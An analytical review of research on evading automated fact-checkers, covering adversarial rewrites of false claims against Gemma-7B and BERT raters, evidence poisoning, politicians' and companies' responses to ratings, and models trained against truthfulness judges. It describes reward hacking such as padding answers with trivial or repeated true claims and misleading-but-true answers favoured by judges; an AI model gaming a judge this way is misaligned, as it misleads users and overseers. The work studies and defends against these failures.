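The table shows three of the five kinds of rewrite. The raters were Gemma-7B and BERT, a much smaller model from 2018. Each rater's percentages cover only the claims it rejected at first.

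| Kind of rewrite | Rewriter | Passed Gemma-7B | Passed with claim intact | Passed BERT | Passed with claim intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details removed or weakened | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Details removed or weakened | Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 0.3% | 49.8% | 0% |
| More complex wording | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| More complex wording | Mistral-7B | 68.3% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 15.1% |
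| Unsupported details added | GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Unsupported details added | Mistral-7B | 41.9% | 6.7% | 39.0% | 12.7% |

When Mistral-7B removed or weakened details, 294 of 375 rewrites passed Gemma-7B, but only one of those still made the original claim. Most of the others had dropped or weakened the detail that made the claim false. Many of Mistral-7B's other rewrites were closer to the evidence than the original claims were, so these attempted attacks had partly corrected the claims. GPT-4.1's complex rewrites were much more faithful. Of the 189 that passed BERT, 171 kept the false claim.

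With complex wording, Mistral-7B has a higher raw success rate than GPT-4.1 against both raters, BERT and Gemma-7B. If only rewrites that keep the claim intact count, GPT-4.1 is more than three times as successful as Mistral-7B against BERT, and the two are about equal against Gemma-7B.

The choice of rater matters just as much. GPT-4.1's complex rewrites got 51.7% of claims past BERT intact, but only 7.5% past Gemma-7B. No combination of rewriter and technique exceeded 8.8% against Gemma-7B. This is far below Leite and colleagues' worst case, although their speaker had 15 attempts at each claim and didn't have to preserve it exactly.

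Researchers often screen rewrites by automatically measuring how similar two texts are, but Cen and colleagues show that this is a weak test. When GPT-4.1 removed details, 41.1% of claims passed Gemma-7B. A similarity screen reduced that share only to 40.3%, while the check for the original claim reduced it to 2.1%. Changing one year or dropping one qualifier leaves two sentences looking almost identical.

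Ou and colleagues' success rates against search-enabled raters probably overstate how often those raters accepted a rewrite that still made the original false claim. For their final scores, they required a rewrite to be fairly similar to the original and not to contradict it, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. But some of the rewrites introduce speculative phrasing, which can make a false claim defensible without contradicting it, as the mayor's "may have cut journey times by up to a fifth" shows.

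Cen and colleagues also took 40 rewrites that had fooled the rater only by changing the false claim, and had GPT-4.1 restore the claim with as few edits as possible. All 40 then met the standard, but only nine still fooled the rater (seven of the 20 tested on BERT and two of the 20 tested on Gemma-7B). Most of these successes therefore depended on giving up the falsehood, although GPT-4.1 was asked only to restore the claim, and a speaker who also tried to keep the rewrite passing might do better.

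People judged 400 of the rewrites and found that about a fifth of those the program accepted had not preserved the claim. The program can also be lenient about attribution. For example, it accepted a rewrite in which GPT-4.1 attributed the 2010 date to "insider reports", although the rewrite literally asserts only what those reports indicated.

### Fifty days or a month and a half

Leite and colleagues require only that a rewritten false claim stay false. They count the plover rewrite as a success because an incubation period of a month and a half is still wrong. The rewrite would almost certainly fail Cen and colleagues' standard, because nobody could recover "50 days" from it.

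For a reader who wants to know about plovers, the rewrite is mostly evasion. The original claim was 20 days too high, and the new one is still about 15 days too high. The speaker removed about a quarter of the exaggeration and got a verdict of "true". Excluding the rewrite from the evasion rate would hide this failure of the rater.

But a rule based only on whether the reworded claim is still false ignores how much the speaker weakened it. If the speaker had lowered the figure to 40 days, the claim would still be false but would mislead readers only half as much as the original. A rater that gets speakers to make that change does some good, even if it wrongly passes the final claim.

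Researchers could settle such cases by showing people each version and asking what they now believe. In the negotiation experiments on paltering, researchers did this by asking sellers what they expected the buyer to build. With this test, researchers could give a speaker partial credit for partly retreating from a claim. They would also catch misleading rewrites in which every statement is true, which don't count as evasion under either standard.

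Another of Leite and colleagues' examples comes closer to abandoning the original claim. The claim that the ending of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* is "unrelated to Thanksgiving" became a claim that it has a "nuanced disconnect from the holiday season", which is so vague that a reader learns almost nothing from it. RoBERTa classified the reworded claim as true, but the only labels available were "true" and "false".

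All four of these tests allow only two verdicts. Many real raters can also answer "not enough information". If they used that label for vague claims, speakers could avoid a bad rating by being vague but couldn't get a good one. The tests don't measure how much protection this would give.

### Stronger raters and fairer tests

BERT and RoBERTa are old, and the chat models that judged the FEVER claims are small. Claims based on Wikipedia are also easier to check than most political claims, because the answer is usually on a page the rater can find. Both sets of researchers supplied that page in their main tests.

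FEVER has been public since 2018, so a language model may have memorised its claims and labels before the test. Leite and colleagues argue that fooling a model that has memorised the answer is all the more impressive. But a model might recognise only the original wording, and then part of the fall in accuracy would come from its no longer recognising the claim. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by a similar amount even though, according to the researchers, it had not seen the claims in its original training, which suggests that memorisation isn't the main cause.

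*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) comes closest to testing the plover trick on stronger models. Aarnes and Setty altered the numbers in claims from fact-checking sites and gave the models evidence. When they rounded the figures in false claims and added "about", GPT-5 rejected 95.1% of the reworded claims, compared with 95.2% of the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on the rounded claims than on the originals.

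Rounding did more harm to true claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 82.7% of true claims as written but only 60.7% after accurate rounding. When the researchers replaced exact figures with ranges that contained them, it accepted 43.9%. GPT-5's acceptance rate fell less, from 76.2% to 75.3% with rounding and 73.4% with ranges. Some strong raters therefore seem more likely to reject an honest speaker's claim for being approximate than to accept a dishonest speaker's false one. However, the false claims may have been easy to reject for other reasons, since a claim can contain errors besides its number.

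The models did much worse when the researchers hid the number in a true claim behind a row of symbols. The researchers counted "false" as the right answer, which GPT-5 gave only 19.7% of the time. Models often filled in the missing figure from the evidence and then judged the completed claim. A speaker who leaves out an awkward figure might benefit from the same tendency, although no speaker would publish a row of symbols.

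*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tested 11 models on scientific claims, including models from the recent Gemma 4 family. Accuracy mostly held steady, but rewriting false claims in a cautious tone raised every model's estimate of the chance that the evidence supported those claims, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Adding a single cautious word raised it by 1 to 4 points.

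Some increase in estimated support is reasonable, because a cautious claim asserts less. A shift of a few points will rarely change a verdict, though it could help a speaker whose claim starts just below the cutoff. Rewriting true claims to impress reviewers slightly lowered their estimated support. Persuasive wording similarly led RoBERTa to reject true claims.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now more than a year old, and both of these tests made fixed kinds of edits without searching for a version that would pass. None of the tests pits a leading model from late 2026 against a speaker who keeps redrafting a false claim. Stronger raters should be harder to fool, but the speaker would also have a stronger rewriter than the seven-billion-parameter model that Leite and colleagues used.

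### Defences

Liu and colleagues surveyed 53 kinds of attack on automated fact-checking and found published defences against only 13. Of the 38 kinds that change or invent claims, they found defences against 10.

An obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the designer adds correctly labelled reworded claims to the rater's training data. Ou and colleagues propose this for raters that can use search but don't test it. Leite and colleagues also leave it for later work and warn that it may not restore a rater's accuracy.

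Several related methods that try to stop the rater from judging a claim by how it sounds have been tested, mostly on older raters. One trains a second model on claims without evidence and subtracts its output from the main rater's, which raised BERT's accuracy on altered claims by about ten points. Another gives less weight to training examples whose wording gives away the answer, and it gained 3.3 points on a test set built to remove such clues.

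These gains come from fixed test sets. Real speakers would respond to the retrained rater with new wording, and the rater would need retraining again.

Bethany and colleagues noticed that their successful rewrites were hard to read, so they tried simplifying each text before rating it. This reduced the rewrites' effectiveness by up to 65%, a large reduction for such a simple step. However, a speaker who knew about the defence could aim for rewrites that still work after simplification. Simplification also won't restore precision that a rewrite has removed, as when "50 days" becomes "one and a half months".

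Aarnes and Setty instead showed the rater a few altered claims with the correct verdicts. With these examples, Qwen3-32B, an open model, rejected 68% of claims with hidden numbers, up from 16%. But it also accepted only 59% of true claims with accurately rounded numbers, down from 74%. A test that used only false claims would not have shown this drop.

None of these defences protects a rater whose evidence is false. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, added AI-written falsehoods to the evidence used to train a rater. When these made up 7.4% of the collection, the rater's F1 score on a six-label test fell by as much as 47%. A filter that removes passages that fit poorly with the other search results recovered 73% to 80% of the loss on that test, and barely reduced performance when the evidence was clean. But the falsehoods weren't designed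 to evade the filter, and the evidence used at test time was clean, so the experiment doesn't cover a speaker who plants a page just before a check. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fact2Fiction*, attacked raters that split a claim into parts and check each one. They used the raters' written explanations to tailor false evidence to each part, and had success rates 8.9% to 21.2% higher than earlier attacks. The speaker may not need to disguise the source. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, found that one false sentence about a competitor, published openly in a product's own listing, swayed 50.7% of the choices made by 13 AI agents.

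## How politicians and companies changed their language when rated

In the laboratory tests, a program reworded every false claim researchers gave it and lost nothing if the new version failed. A politician can also drop a false claim, and has to consider how voters will react. Field studies show how politicians and companies respond when their language is rated, but none involves an AI system that judges truth. Human fact-checkers rated the politicians, and word-counting software rated the companies.

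### Ten Italian politicians

Fact-checkers choose whom to check, so politicians with bad ratings differ from other politicians in many ways besides the rating. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) dealt with this by persuading Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, to choose whom to check at random.

Researchers followed 55 middle-ranking members of Italy's parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and collected all their statements from the country's main news agencies. In each of ten weeks, software picked out the statements that were specific enough to check, and the fact-checking organization Pagella Politica identified the incorrect ones, counting half-truths as incorrect. The researchers then drew one politician at random from those who had made an incorrect statement, and one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published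 its verdict the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. It had agreed to publish no other checks of the 55 during the study.

The other politicians learned of each verdict from online advertisements shown around the parliament building. The study could therefore come closer to measuring the effect of receiving a bad rating rather than that of being reminded that fact-checkers exist.

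The table shows how the ten politicians' weekly output changed after the verdict, compared with politicians whom Pagella Politica had not checked. The last column gives the 95% range implied by the standard errors.

| Statements per week | Average before | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 | −0.66 to −0.09 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 | −0.60 to +0.52 |
| All checkable statements | 1.73 | −0.42 | −1.17 to +0.34 |
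| All statements | 52.2 | −6.5 | −13.1 to +0.1 |

Incorrect statements fell by more than half from their earlier average, a drop of just over a quarter of a standard deviation that lasted up to eight weeks.

Part of the fall would have happened anyway. Politicians entered the draw only if they had made an incorrect statement the week before, and people who have just had a bad week tend to have a better one next. To see how much this mattered, Mattozzi and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,100 times, each time pretending that the draw had picked other eligible politicians. These politicians also made fewer incorrect statements afterwards, but the fall among those actually drawn was more than twice the average fall in the pretend draws and larger than in any of them. A direct comparison with other eligible politicians gives a fall of 0.27 incorrect statements a week, or 40% of the earlier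 average, which is probably the better estimate.

Ten people is still a very small group. Between them they made about 20 incorrect statements in the three weeks before the first verdict, so one talkative politician could move the average a lot. Mattozzi and colleagues reply that a much larger experiment would have disrupted the fact-checkers' normal work, and that they found the same pattern in a pilot and in an observational study. The three datasets cover 86 politicians, 20 of whom received a negative verdict. This makes a fluke less likely, but in the observational data journalists chose whom to check, which is the problem the random draw was meant to solve.

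### What took the place of the false statements

Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that politicians replaced incorrect statements with silence or with statements too vague to check, and that the number of correct statements did not change. The evidence that politicians said less is reasonable. The ten politicians made about 6.5 fewer statements a week, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

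The evidence for vagueness is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. About 50 of these politicians' 52 weekly statements were uncheckable to begin with. Taken at face value, the averages imply that uncheckable statements also fell, to about 44 a week, while their share of the total rose slightly, from 96.7% to 97.1%. So the politicians' language became vaguer mainly in the sense that they made fewer checkable claims. The study doesn't trace individual claims, so it doesn't show whether anyone replaced a particular falsehood with a vague version of it.

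The data also don't rule out that speakers replaced false statements with correct ones. The best estimate of the change in correct statements is close to zero, but the range around it extends to an increase of half a statement per week, which would be enough to replace every missing false statement.

Still, ratings most likely made these politicians say fewer false things without making them say more true ones. If so, their statements became more accurate but no more informative for voters. This fits Kartik's model if voters aren't suspicious enough of silence and vagueness.

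### Why a bad rating changed their behaviour

Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that the politicians had made honest mistakes and learned from a verdict to check their facts, partly because correct statements didn't increase and partly because politicians with a negative verdict in the previous year responded more strongly than those without one. The researchers also doubt that the politicians expected another check soon. Pagella Politica seldom returned to the same middle-ranking politician, and when it did, the typical gap between negative verdicts was 98 days.

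Their preferred explanation is that each further bad rating hurts more than the last. Voters may forgive one falsehood but not three, or a party may pass over a repeat offender for promotion. This is plausible but has little direct support. Only two of the ten politicians had received a negative verdict in the previous year, so the evidence that repeat offenders respond more strongly comes from two people.

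If the explanation is right, ratings deter speakers most when they accumulate under a speaker's name. Anonymous users who can start again under a new name have much less reason to worry about a second bad rating.

The study also does not show how politicians would behave if nobody fact-checked them. Every politician in it knew that fact-checkers existed, so it measures only the effect of one more negative verdict.

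### A warning letter to American legislators

An earlier experiment tested the threat of a rating instead of the rating itself. Before the November 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, randomly divided 1,169 state legislators from nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner into three groups. One group received three letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputations and chances of re-election, with two examples of "Pants on Fire" verdicts. Another received letters saying only that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and the third received nothing.

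The warning seems to have annoyed its recipients. Each letter came with a postcard to sign and return, and 21% of the warned legislators sent it back, compared with 34% of those who received the neutral letter.

It may also have made them more careful. Reason's *Does Correcting Politicians Make Them More Truthful?* reports as the main result that PolitiFact or a news outlet questioned the accuracy of four warned legislators (1.0%) and 21 of the others (2.7%). The difference is statistically significant but small in absolute terms. If the warned legislators had been questioned at the same rate as the others, the count would have been about ten or eleven instead of four.

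The outcome is also harder to interpret than the Italian one, because it counts only statements that someone chose to challenge. A legislator who switched from false claims to vague ones would appear to improve as much as one who switched to true claims. Mattozzi and colleagues add that the experiment found no statistically significant effect on PolitiFact's ratings alone, and that the letter combined several messages, any of which might have caused the change.

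Both experiments nevertheless point in the same direction. Politicians do respond to ratings, even when the chance of receiving one is low.

### Companies and a published list of negative words

American companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Investment funds use software to read these reports, often by counting negative words. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used filings from 2003 to 2016 to examine whether companies adapted to this software.

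The researchers first needed to know which companies had many machine readers. The regulator's website recorded every download, so they classed an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in one day. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or 78% of that year's total. Quantitative hedge funds such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma were among the heaviest users. The researchers predicted each new report's machine readership from downloads of the company's reports over roughly the previous year.

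The test uses two lists of negative words. Researchers had long used a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, designed with human readers in mind. In 2011, the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents. They found that almost three-quarters of the words the Harvard dictionary counts as negative, such as "liability", usually aren't negative in finance. Their list soon became a standard tool for trading software.

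After 2011, companies with more machine readers used fewer words from the new list. A one-standard-deviation rise in expected machine readership, roughly a sixfold rise in downloads, was associated with 9 to 11 fewer listed words per 10,000, compared with an average of about 163. Their use of words from the Harvard list did not fall in the same way.

This comparison rules out several other explanations. A company that has a good year or adopts a more cheerful house style should use fewer negative words of every kind. Neither change would explain a drop that was confined to the list machines use, began when that list appeared, and was largest among companies with the most machine readers. Before 2011, the difference between companies' use of words from the two lists had also followed similar trends at companies with many machine readers and those with few.

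The Harvard list is an imperfect control, however, because the newer list concentrates on signs of financial trouble, such as "restatement" and "misstatement". A company whose finances improved might stop using those words but keep writing "liability", which it needs in any balance sheet. Cao and colleagues reduce this concern by adjusting for profits, growth and share returns. Improved finances could still explain the result only if companies with many machine readers became less troubled just after 2011 in ways that none of those figures captured.

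The researchers also list the words whose use fell most, including "restatement", "declined", "misstatement" and "late". This list is weaker evidence because it compares all companies before and after 2011, and the earlier years include the financial crisis. Companies may have had fewer restatements to report after 2011.

All these results concern tone. A company that has corrected its accounts can lower its count of negative words by writing "revision" instead of "restatement", without making the report any more or less true. The count could also fall because the company left something out or had less bad news. Word counts alone can't distinguish between these causes.

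Companies changed their wording only modestly, even though words are easy to change. One likely reason is that regulators and lawyers also read the reports and expect companies to describe bad news in recognisable terms, which leaves companies less room to game the machine.

Not all the adaptation was gaming. Companies with more machine readers also produced reports that software could process more easily, for instance by marking tables properly, which helps readers who use software. Downloads by humans were not associated with this kind of readability. On earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, managers of these companies also sounded more positive to voice-analysis software, even after the researchers controlled for how far the results had beaten forecasts. However, the recordings begin in 2010, and the researchers had no event like the publication of the word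 list to help them separate the influence of machines from other differences between companies.

### Writing for language models

Language models don't count words from a fixed list, so companies now have to guess what influences the models. DFIN, which sells filing services, already offers advice in a blog post, *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), which tells businesses that analysts increasingly use language models to summarise their reports and compare their risks.

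File format appears to affect how often chatbots use a company's report. USTP's *Study*, from an Austrian university, found that company reports published as web pages were three times more likely to appear in chatbots' answers than reports published as PDFs. ChatGPT used outside sources in 24% of cases when a company's report was a PDF, and in 7% when it was a web page. A company that publishes the same text as a web page instead of a PDF therefore gains more influence over what a chatbot tells people about it.

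The order of the text may matter too. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* describes a class in which students try to make AI readers more favourable to a company by moving paragraphs of its annual report without rewriting them. This works because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. The exercise shows that companies could do this, but it isn't evidence that they do. Reordering would be hard to catch by checking claims, because every sentence stays the same.

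We have better evidence about companies using AI to write than about companies tailoring their writing to AI readers. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive but didn't appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to distort information relied on it less. Irons's *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found that after early 2023 AI-like text became more common in managers' prepared remarks but not in their answers to questions. Investors may therefore learn something from live answers that is hidden in polished text, at least until managers can consult a model while they speak.

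These findings are reassuring about the use of AI as a writing aid, but they offer little evidence about a company that repeatedly tests drafts on the models its investors use. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that investor relations departments were testing drafts on software before language models became common.

### What the laboratory and the field can each measure

In a laboratory test, researchers start with a claim they know to be false and keep every version of it, so they can count how many versions pass and check whether each still makes the original claim.

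Field researchers usually don't see speakers' drafts. If the mayor replaced the citywide claim with the post about the number 12 before publishing, a researcher would record only true statements. Successful gaming is recorded as "correct" or "uncheckable", so a drop in recorded falsehoods may overstate how much more truthful speakers have become. A field study could reduce this problem by asking readers what they concluded from each message.

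Laboratory tests have the opposite weakness, since their speakers can't stay silent and have no reputation to protect. Evasion rates cover only speakers who insist on making a false claim, and some Italian politicians apparently decided that doing so wasn't worth the trouble. The change in company filings also took years to develop, and only some companies had much reason to make it. A designer who relied on laboratory results alone would probably overestimate how often speakers reword false claims and overlook how often they stop making checkable ones.

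However, the politicians faced a visible penalty from a respected human organisation. An automated rater whose mistakes are well known might deter them less, and would give them an easier way to avoid a bad rating if they could test their wording on it in private.

### A speaker with power over the rater

Neither the Italian politicians nor the companies controlled the system that rated them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a government website with a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok. The chatbot is meant to help people find federal services, but reporters immediately asked it about Trump's claims.

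*Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) describes the Associated Press's tests of the site's chatbot. The chatbot replied that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Some answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot said it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions.

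The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on 30 September the chatbot declined to discuss past elections but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever.

The chatbot's answers were also inconsistent. Lotz (*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, 2026) and an editor in New Jersey both got refusals that morning, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. Rephrasing the question sometimes changed the response. By the time the article appeared that evening, Lotz was again getting answers like the original ones.

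Nobody outside the government has established why the chatbot's answers changed. The headline on Weissert's article blames the White House, but the article itself describes only the change. The White House said that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate information, which neither confirms nor denies an intervention. Lotz asked the General Services Administration about the chatbot's restrictions, but the agency did not immediately reply.

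Officials may have added an instruction to avoid politics and later relaxed it. But experts who spoke to Lotz also offered innocent explanations. Questions about elections may be borderline cases of what the chatbot treats as political, so that chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also differ in what they treat as political. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, which could explain why people asking at the same time got different replies. Stored answers alone can't explain why refusals began, though, and chance alone doesn't easily explain why several reporters found refusals only after the launch.

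Whatever the cause, the chatbot stopped rating the false claims rather than endorsing them, a failure that is harder to notice. Milgrom's buyers would take such silence as a bad sign, but a user who sees a refusal to discuss politics has no reason to suspect that the chatbot is withholding an answer, since a chatbot for government services might sensibly have such a rule. The public could notice this change because reporters had earlier asked the chatbot the same questions and published its replies.

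## AI models trained to satisfy a truthfulness judge

An AI model in training may receive millions of verdicts, far more than the politicians in the Italian experiment, who rarely received one and could decide how to react to it. Training automatically makes the model give more of the kinds of answers that its rater (usually called a judge or grader in this role) scores highly. The model can end up wording its claims as if it had studied the judge closely, even if nothing inside it represents the judge.

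### How training selects answers

Suppose a developer asks a model how much the new bus lanes have cut journey times, and the model produces four answers. The first gives the true average, 5%, and adds a plausible reason that the judge can't confirm. The second puts the cut at 20%. The third correctly states that the number 12 bus now takes 24 minutes instead of 30. The fourth gives the right average but the wrong opening date for the lanes. A judge that checks each claim separately might score the four answers 0.7, 0.1, 1.0 and 0.6.

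A common procedure, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's average from each score. The average here is 0.6, which leaves +0.1, −0.5, +0.4 and 0. Training then makes answers with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely, in proportion to the size of the number. This makes the false claim much rarer, but it reinforces the misleading answer about the number 12 four times as strongly as the best honest one.

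A developer can also leave the model unchanged, sample *n* answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-*n* sampling, is like testing several drafts of a statement and publishing the most successful.

Strategic classification penalises a speaker for every change they make. Training has a rough equivalent, because developers usually limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the trained model gives every answer as often as the original did, and grows as the model favours answers that the original rarely gave. The model can therefore adopt a misleading kind of answer with little drift if the original already gave that kind fairly often.

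### Better answers, then worse ones

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how answer quality changes as a language model is optimised more strongly for a high score from an imperfect judge. The judges were reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters served as the ground truth. The researchers trained smaller judges on its preferences, optimised a language model to score well with them, and then scored its answers with the large reward model.

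The small judge's score kept rising, while the large one's rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the large judge's score:

best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*).

Here α sets how quickly answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation offsets that improvement. Both depend on the judge, and neither has its earlier meaning. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the whole curve can be calculated by hand. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

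| Answers sampled per question | KL divergence | *d* | True quality gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks when *d* is α/2β, which here requires choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 gives hardly better quality than choosing from four. A better judge has a smaller β. If β were half as large, the peak would be twice as high, but a developer would need about 24 million answers per question to reach it.

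Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Results for single questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small judge picked "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. It scored this answer almost four times as high as "A sponge", but the large judge scored it below average.

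They attribute the two constants, α and β, to different kinds of error. If the judge's score is the true quality plus random noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for favorable noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. This lowers α but can't make answers worse. The decline in quality comes mostly from β, which they link to answers unlike any the judge learned from. For example, a judge might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

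If the developer collects fresh preferences and refits the judge *k* times during reinforcement learning, as described earlier, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. The paper derives this from simplifying assumptions and does not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate judge, and fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to them. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

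Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how a judge's training data limits the gain. A judge trained on *M* comparisons has information about at most 2*M* answers. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, even the best of that many answers can be expected to beat the average by at most about √(2 ln(1 + 2*M*)) standard deviations, which is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million. The permitted drift, *K*, also limits the gain, to √(2*K*) standard deviations, and the lower limit applies. Developers should therefore increase the permitted drift only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

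The test used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free preferences, a curve based on the square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth.

In all these experiments, the "truth" is another model's opinion or preference. A truthfulness judge that looks up evidence has different weaknesses, and there is no reason to expect the same constants or even the same curve. But it may still pick well among ten answers and badly among 10,000, so a developer can't infer from its accuracy on ordinary answers how hard it is safe to optimise against it.

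### Gaming a count of true claims

Many truthfulness judges, like FActScore, measure factual precision, which is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its precision by making fewer claims, stating common knowledge, repeating itself, or changing the subject to one on which it makes fewer errors.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested trivial and repeated claims in *CORE*. They wrote a few biographies full of obvious facts and a few full of repetition, then trained two models, Mistral-7B and the far weaker GPT-2 from 2019, to imitate each style. They also built a filter, Core, that selects which claims count before the judge checks them.

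| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 writing platitudes scored 28 points higher than Mistral-7B writing real biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

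Core drops any claim that another selected claim already implies, so ten versions of "she is a footballer" count once. It also weights each claim by how surprising it is. The weight is the negative logarithm of the claim's probability given a list of things true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". A claim that is 95% likely given that list has a weight of 0.05, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3. Core then picks the compatible set of claims with the greatest total weight.

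On medical questions, where Jiang and colleagues used a judge that searches the web, the filter cut the score of Mistral-7B's trivial answers from 83.6% to 4.2%, but it also cut the score of the model's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. The test has the same weakness as the defences against rewording described earlier. Jiang and colleagues showed the models how to game the original score and measured whether the filter caught them, but they did not train a model against the filtered score. That score might reward surprising claims that are true but beside the point.

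In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a claim-counting judge to train a speaker, the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The judge was VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer and looks each one up with Google. In an early run, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

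Their repair is a reward with three parts. If an answer contains *T* claims and the evidence supports *F* of them, the reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ*R*.

The first part is precision, the second rewards detail, and *R* is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The table shows averages over six question sets. The last column is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

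| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

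Rewarding both precision and detail produced the highest precision in the table and more supported claims than rewarding precision alone, but the answers did worst in GPT-4o's preference judgments. According to Chen and colleagues, the model had padded its answers with general facts barely related to the question. Replacing the detail reward with the relevance reward fixed most of this but lowered precision by about six points.

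They also warn that a model rewarded only for precision will learn to give short answers, but in the table supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. One likely reason is the "+ 1" in the formula, which they added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer containing one true claim scores 0.5 and an answer containing 50 true claims scores 0.98, so the precision reward favours longer answers. An earlier stage of their training supports the warning better. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model on the one with the highest precision, calculated without the "+ 1". Precision rose by 11 points, and supported claims fell by a quarter.

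*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies the check earlier, to the model's reasoning steps. Its reward combines the correctness of the final answer with the share of steps that the evidence supports. Including the final answer keeps the reward tied to correctness, though a model might still raise the share of supported steps by adding obvious ones.

### How much of the gain is real

The same table contains some of the best evidence that training against a truthfulness judge works. With the precision and relevance rewards, the model made about 40 claims per answer instead of 46. Unsupported claims fell by half, while supported claims rose. If the model had only learned to leave out uncertain claims, supported claims would not have increased.

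The final test was partly independent of the training. Chen and colleagues trained against their own fast version of VeriScore, which ran on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested with the original version, which uses different models to extract and check claims. They also switched the relevance judge from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. A model that had only learned the quirks of one judge should have lost most of its advantage.

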